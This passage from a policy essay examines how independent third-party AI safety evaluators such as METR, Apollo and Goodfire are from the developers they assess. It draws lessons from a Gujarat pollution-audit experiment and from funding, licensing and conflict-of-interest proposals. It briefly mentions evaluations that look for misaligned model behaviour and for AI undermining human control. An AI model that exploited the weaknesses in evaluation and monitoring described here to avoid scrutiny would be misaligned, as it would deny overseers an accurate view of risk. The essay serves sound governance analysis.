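METR's work has also shown something about how a developer presents its own figures. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report existed in a public version and a private one that METR could read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares their accounts of how much AI had accelerated the company's research:

| Account | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
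| Anthropic's private version | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though a figure above 2 was "plausible" |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 on one leading indicator |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure the company was. Since the public could not read the private version, the omission might never have been noticed without an outside reader.

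The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had been blunter in May about the same part of an earlier risk report, saying it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's known difficulty answering such surveys accurately.

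An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would hardly have published these reviews, but they don't rule out milder influence. A company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning as long as the evaluator agrees that the risk is low, and METR did agree in its final verdict about the July models. It may have agreed simply because the risk was low. An evaluator's independence will be harder to maintain when the evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the developer disagrees.

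### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. It bases each assessor's access on what the evaluation needs, and that access can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

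Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and produce two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

The clause on conversations with employees is more restrictive. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from the system's records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

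A reasonable case for this rule is that employees can be mistaken, and they may speak more openly if a casual remark won't appear in a report the next month. But OpenAI holds most of the records that Apollo would need to confirm the engineer's story. The right to disclose a refusal helps only if readers pay attention to the disclosure, and a sentence about a missing attestation is much less striking than one about a missing monitor.

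A developer can limit the scope of an evaluation while leaving the evaluator free within it, as in METR's agreement with OpenAI. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and the agreed access. The largest run is a sensible place to look because one might expect new problems there, but a clean result would still be little evidence about OpenAI's other models.

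Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, and Mowshowitz remarks that it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might one day be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with likely buyers. AEF-1's questions about current jobs and investments might not reveal this incentive.

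Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes its general rules on such matters. Apollo's work at OpenAI began too recently to show whether the terms allow it to publish something OpenAI dislikes.

### How independent is METR?

METR has become the main test case because it works with more leading developers than most evaluators do and discloses more about its own weaknesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. The essay appeared on 16 September, after Amodei had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared such evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks.

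METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges begins with these ties, arguing that accountants with similar ties to a company would probably have to withdraw from auditing it. That standard is fair for someone who signs an audit, but it would be difficult to apply across such a small field. METR could at least keep staff from assessing companies where they have close ties.

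The next objection is that METR is too small. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's website now lists 27 technical staff, so Gyges's suggestion that only a tiny fraction of its employees do the relevant work is probably an underestimate. But two and a half people working for eleven weeks is only slightly more than half a year of one person's time. That may be enough to answer one question about Anthropic, but it is nowhere near enough to supervise the company.

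METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens", but it depends on them less than it once might have. METR's *Updates* reports that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That money could presumably buy a good deal of ordinary model use, but donations can't buy access to unreleased models.

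Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR began inside an organisation that Coefficient had funded. It later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had also funded. Gyges suspects everyone knew the money would end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

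Under its published rules, METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. The rules don't exclude money that came from a developer's investors through another organisation. If the RAND grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh of the total, which is significant, but METR could still work without it.

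Gyges ranks revocable access last among the objections, but it may be the strongest. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. The comparison with banking supervision therefore seems misleading, as Gyges argues, even if one rejects the harsher accusations of bad faith.

METR has claimed much less than Amodei's comparison implies. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic's October statement also describes a more modest aim, narrowing the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know. METR's comparison of the public and private risk reports showed that an evaluator without legal power can do that fairly well.

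Some people at METR share the worry about judgements that outsiders cannot check. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, wrote in her own name in late September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" went beyond what the science supported. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so the evidence should be public rather than left to opaque judgement. Her argument applies fairly strongly to the redacted report that METR published six weeks later.

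### What METR left out

The closest thing to evidence of distortion comes from METR's own account of its risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR let each participating company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers of the final report cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the published group will look safer than the industry is, even if the report describes each company accurately.

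METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main question.

Careful researchers leave out weak claims, but if METR did so more strictly for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, the report would be slightly too kind to the companies. Many buyers particularly want comparisons between developers. METR stands by its conclusions, and the four companies had no right to approve the final publication. To test this persuasively, someone outside METR would need to read the omitted claims and redacted passages and judge whether the conclusions should have been harsher.

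## What would keep evaluators independent?

The best evidence on keeping evaluators honest comes from a two-year experiment with auditors of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned to factories, paid and supervised, then measured whether the auditors told the truth (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

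From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports, but the regulator hardly checked their work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

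### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
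- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

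Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. This matters for AI because developers often defend an arrangement by citing the evaluator's good reputation.

The plants also polluted less once they faced accurate audits. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.) Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was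 over ten times the limit.

Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment, reports that academic auditors recheck the work and that India's national clean-air programme encourages other states to copy the scheme. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015. Such figures would be useful because Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and the people rechecking them might eventually collude.

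### What AI could copy

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when the fee is fixed. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take the higher fee and skip the work. A government that set up a central fund for AI evaluation without the rechecks would be trying something the experiment did not test.

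A flat fee would be easy to copy. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

Rechecking is harder still, because two honest evaluators can disagree about a model if one is better at drawing out its abilities, whereas two chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. One alternative is to plant known faults. A regulator could arrange for an evaluator to receive a model secretly altered to omit penicillin allergies, and see whether the evaluator noticed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something like this, based on proficiency tests for forensic laboratories, in which staff don't know which cases are real.

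The rechecks would also have to be frequent. If an evaluator could gain $10 million from leniency but would lose $50 million if caught, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 20% to keep it honest. Rechecking a fifth of all evaluations is enough only if rechecks always detect leniency. If they detect it half the time, the regulator has to recheck 40%.

Accuracy bonuses may be the hardest part to copy, since nobody knows a model's true failure rate. Paying evaluators for each fault they find would encourage them to exaggerate, and Kalkar and colleagues oppose it. A bonus for finding planted faults would be safer.

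Gujarat also had a law that required the audits and a regulator that punished at least the worst results, and most governments have neither for AI. Even with both, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year. The improvement might also be smaller for AI, because Gujarat's old system was extremely bad and nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results on anything like that scale.

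The experiment is probably a better guide to ordinary AI products than to the most advanced models. Hundreds of companies might sell AI software to hospitals, and dozens of laboratories could learn to test it. A health regulator could assign laboratories to half of those companies, let the rest choose their own, and retest a sample of products from both groups. There are only about half a dozen leading American developers of advanced models, too few for such an experiment to give a clear answer.

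### A fund that chooses and pays

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. The law would require companies to pay in advance. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and a committee of fixed-term members would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found.

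In the hospital's case, the company selling the discharge-letter software would pay the fee, and the fund would choose a laboratory with clinical experience. The hospital would know that the seller had not picked a lenient laboratory, and the laboratory would have no reason to please the seller to win more work.

Such a fund would need legislation, staff and some time to set up. Developers would still control evaluators' access, so the same law would have to give evaluators a right to the evidence they need.

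Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in regulated sectors and an industry body that collects a levy. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But this incentive covers only harms that lead to claims, and a patient who never learns why the hospital gave him the wrong drug will not make one. They don't recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Under its contract with Accenture, however, Anthropic pays its evaluator directly.

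### Rules about shares, advice and jobs

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can lose money by publishing an unfavorable result. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds shares directly in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues would ban such holdings only for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose theirs. Many people who understand these models used to work for the developers, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a strict ban could exclude some of the most knowledgeable evaluators. Disclosure seems enough for a specialist who answers one technical question, but not for anyone who helps write the conclusions.

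Other kinds of auditing commonly limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Otherwise, evaluators would need other customers, such as hospitals and banks.

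An evaluator that also sells advice might exaggerate a fault to sell the repair, or overlook one to protect a larger consulting contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. The developer would lose the help of the people who know the fault best, although the evaluators could still describe the fault and specify what evidence would show that it was gone.

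Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets. These would also protect independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year may soften a report now.

Waiting periods can also apply to people who leave a developer to become evaluators. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work on an evaluation as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They admit that the lead auditor could become a figurehead while the subcontractor did the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally might help, as it has in financial auditing.

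Rotating evaluators regularly keeps them from getting too friendly with a developer's staff, but each new team has to learn the company's systems again. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less burdensome substitute, which is to have the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same auditor wasn't enough by itself, because an auditor who left one plant still needed a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

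### Freedom to publish and protection from lawsuits

Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator and give developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about evidence they cannot see.

Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the public body that oversees evaluators. That would have helped with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed, since the body could have read the missing evidence and said publicly whether it supported METR's estimate. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks, and some would worry about what else a government might do with their trade secrets.

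Charnock and colleagues point out that a contract with a safe harbor against lawsuits must also specify when the protection ends, for instance if an evaluator copies data without permission.

Some researchers test models without a contract to protect them. They can be more independent than any hired evaluator, since the developer neither invites nor pays them. But looking for security flaws in a public chatbot may require breaking its terms of use, and the company could then close the researcher's account or sue. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect such work if it follows established good practice. However, a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and the company's monitoring software may not distinguish between them. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would also warn the developer that a test was coming.

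### Licences and repeat checks

If evaluators need a licence, a public body can discipline them by revoking it. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to test AI classroom tutors would not automatically be qualified to test cyberattack abilities. The oversight body would review a random sample of each evaluator's work, along with high-stakes cases and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work and could lead to the loss of its licence.

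Gujarat could already revoke licences before the experiment, but most of the false reports went unpunished because nobody was looking for them. The review therefore matters more than the power to revoke. Revoking a licence may also be hard in a small field. If only three organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, a regulator will hesitate to close one. Evaluators are more likely to believe the threat of a smaller penalty, such as a six-month pause in new work.

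The fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would reserve money for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. A public institute such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute could repeat some evaluations of the most advanced models. Each repeat takes money and staff time, and the developer has to keep the tested version available. METR could not question the main model in OpenAI's July incident because OpenAI had already shut it down.

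### Four institutions as models

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions for their funding plan. Four of them divide the work in quite different ways:

| Institution | What it does | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer or the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), United States | Inspects the auditors of public companies | Public companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | Companies still choose their own auditors; the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect |
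| "Skilled person" reviews, Britain | Examine a financial firm when the regulator demands it | The firm | The regulator or the firm |
| Health Effects Institute, United States | Studies the effects of air pollution on health | The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Committees that work independently of the funders |
| Oversight Board, Meta | Hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The Board chooses its cases |

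The PCAOB has been willing to publish bad news. Its inspectors found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick some of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these are poor results after two decades of inspections, and one reason may be that companies continue to choose and pay their auditors.

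The PCAOB's history also supports cooling-off periods. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. An AI evaluator who joined a developer could likewise bring it private test questions.

Compulsory fees protect the PCAOB from the companies, but not from politicians. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate removed that provision. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

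British skilled-person reviews show that a firm can pay for a review without controlling it, provided a regulator ordered it. In the best-known one, the consultancy Promontory found widespread mistreatment of struggling small businesses by the Royal Bank of Scotland, which was paying for the review. The regulator published only a summary, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. One case can't show how most of these reviews turn out, and many never become public.

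The Health Effects Institute has perhaps the most encouraging record. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and industry groups disputed the results. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data. In 2000 it reported that the original findings largely held up, which was unwelcome to the car makers that supplied much of its budget. Having a regulator with different interests as the other main funder helped. But the work took about three years, and few AI models stay on the market that long.

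Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million at the start and has added more since, most recently in 2026. Meta cannot dismiss a member unless a separate group of trustees agrees. The Board has overruled Meta in most of the cases it has decided, but in 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025, Meta announced major changes to its content rules, which the Board later criticised as hasty. The trust protects the members' jobs, but it doesn't give them a right to information or guarantee that Meta will keep paying.

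None of these four institutions has had a test like Gujarat's, with a comparison group, so their records show what is possible and what can go wrong, but not how much difference each arrangement made.

### Too few experts, and most have ties

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Many have worked for developers or know people who do. If a government banned everyone with such ties from evaluating, hardly any evaluators would be left.

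This is a good argument against very broad bans, at least for now, but a much weaker one against changing who pays, since an evaluator with friends at a developer can work for a fund as easily as for the developer. Governments can also make better use of the experts they have. A team testing the hospital's software might need only one expert in language models, along with doctors, a statistician and someone good at interviewing staff. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on helping new evaluators get started.

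A shortage of evaluators could even make them more independent if evaluations were compulsory, because an evaluator with a waiting list can afford to lose a client. While evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the available evaluators can choose not to be evaluated.

### Fees for small domestic firms

A flat fee would be hard on small companies. If an evaluation costs $2 million, a developer with annual revenue of $20 million pays 10% of its revenue, while one with $20 billion pays 0.01%. A country trying to build up its own industry could end up protecting the foreign market leaders. Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might not launch products if they couldn't afford even a basic audit.

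A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost the small developer $20,000 and the large one $20 million. The International Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories, similarly charges its member brands fees on a sliding scale. Large developers would complain, with some justification, about paying for tests of their competitors, but they also benefit if no other company damages the industry's reputation.

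The government should also base the levy on sales within the country. If it taxed only domestic developers, foreign ones would benefit from a trusted market without paying for it.

Exempting low-risk uses, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, makes more sense than basing exemptions on company size. Exempting small companies altogether would be simpler, but software that misses an allergy is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up.

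### The wrong specialist

Kalkar and colleagues would have the fund decide which evaluators are competent for the job before rotating the work among them or holding a competition. A lottery among all licensed evaluators could instead assign an expert in cyberattacks to test discharge letters. The company could object to the chosen evaluator if it had documented a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications. Several evaluators could also form a team, with one of them responsible for the result.

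That answers most of the objection. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may suit complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For example, an evaluator might stay with an AI developer for two or three years, provided the developer had no say in any extension. Assignment achieves less when only one organisation is qualified, because the developer knows in advance who is coming and the fund has no real choice.

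### A government that wants good results

Evaluators paid by a public fund instead of by developers would depend on the government, and a government that promotes its AI industry has its own reasons to be lenient. It could appoint friendly people to the fund's committee or cut the budget after an embarrassing report. If the fund supplied nearly all their income, evaluators would have more to fear from it than from any single developer.

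Kalkar and colleagues partly answer this question. Under their proposal, the licensing body need not be part of the government, the fund would have its own governors, and independent accountants would examine its books every year. But a publicly accountable body would still approve the fund's budget and fees, which leaves politicians a way to apply pressure.

For a country trying to build trust in its own developers, this is the most serious objection. Having two funders who want different things, as the Health Effects Institute does, could reduce the danger. Hospitals and other large buyers could share control of an AI fund with the government, since they suffer when a bad model passes. The law could set the levy as a fixed percentage, so that a minister could not cut it without going back to the legislature. A foreign institute could repeat some of the evaluations. In Gujarat, the state's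 High Court created the audit system while the state government was emphasising economic growth.

### Who gains from stricter rules

Many of the people who propose these reforms would benefit from them. Accredited assurance firms such as Schellman would face fewer competitors if the law required accreditation. Kalkar and three co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and the compulsory fund they propose would create a great deal of work for evaluators. Brundage runs an institute that promotes audits, and his co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions.

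Their arguments may still be right, and few people without a stake know enough to make them. But a government should look closely at what any proposed accreditation would require. Requiring certificates in general management systems would favour large established firms, even if they had never tested a language model, while requiring every applicant to find planted faults would favour those best at finding them. Kalkar's and Brundage's proposals both include outside checks on the evaluators' work. This counts in their favour, because an evaluator that only wanted a protected market would have little reason to ask for such checks.
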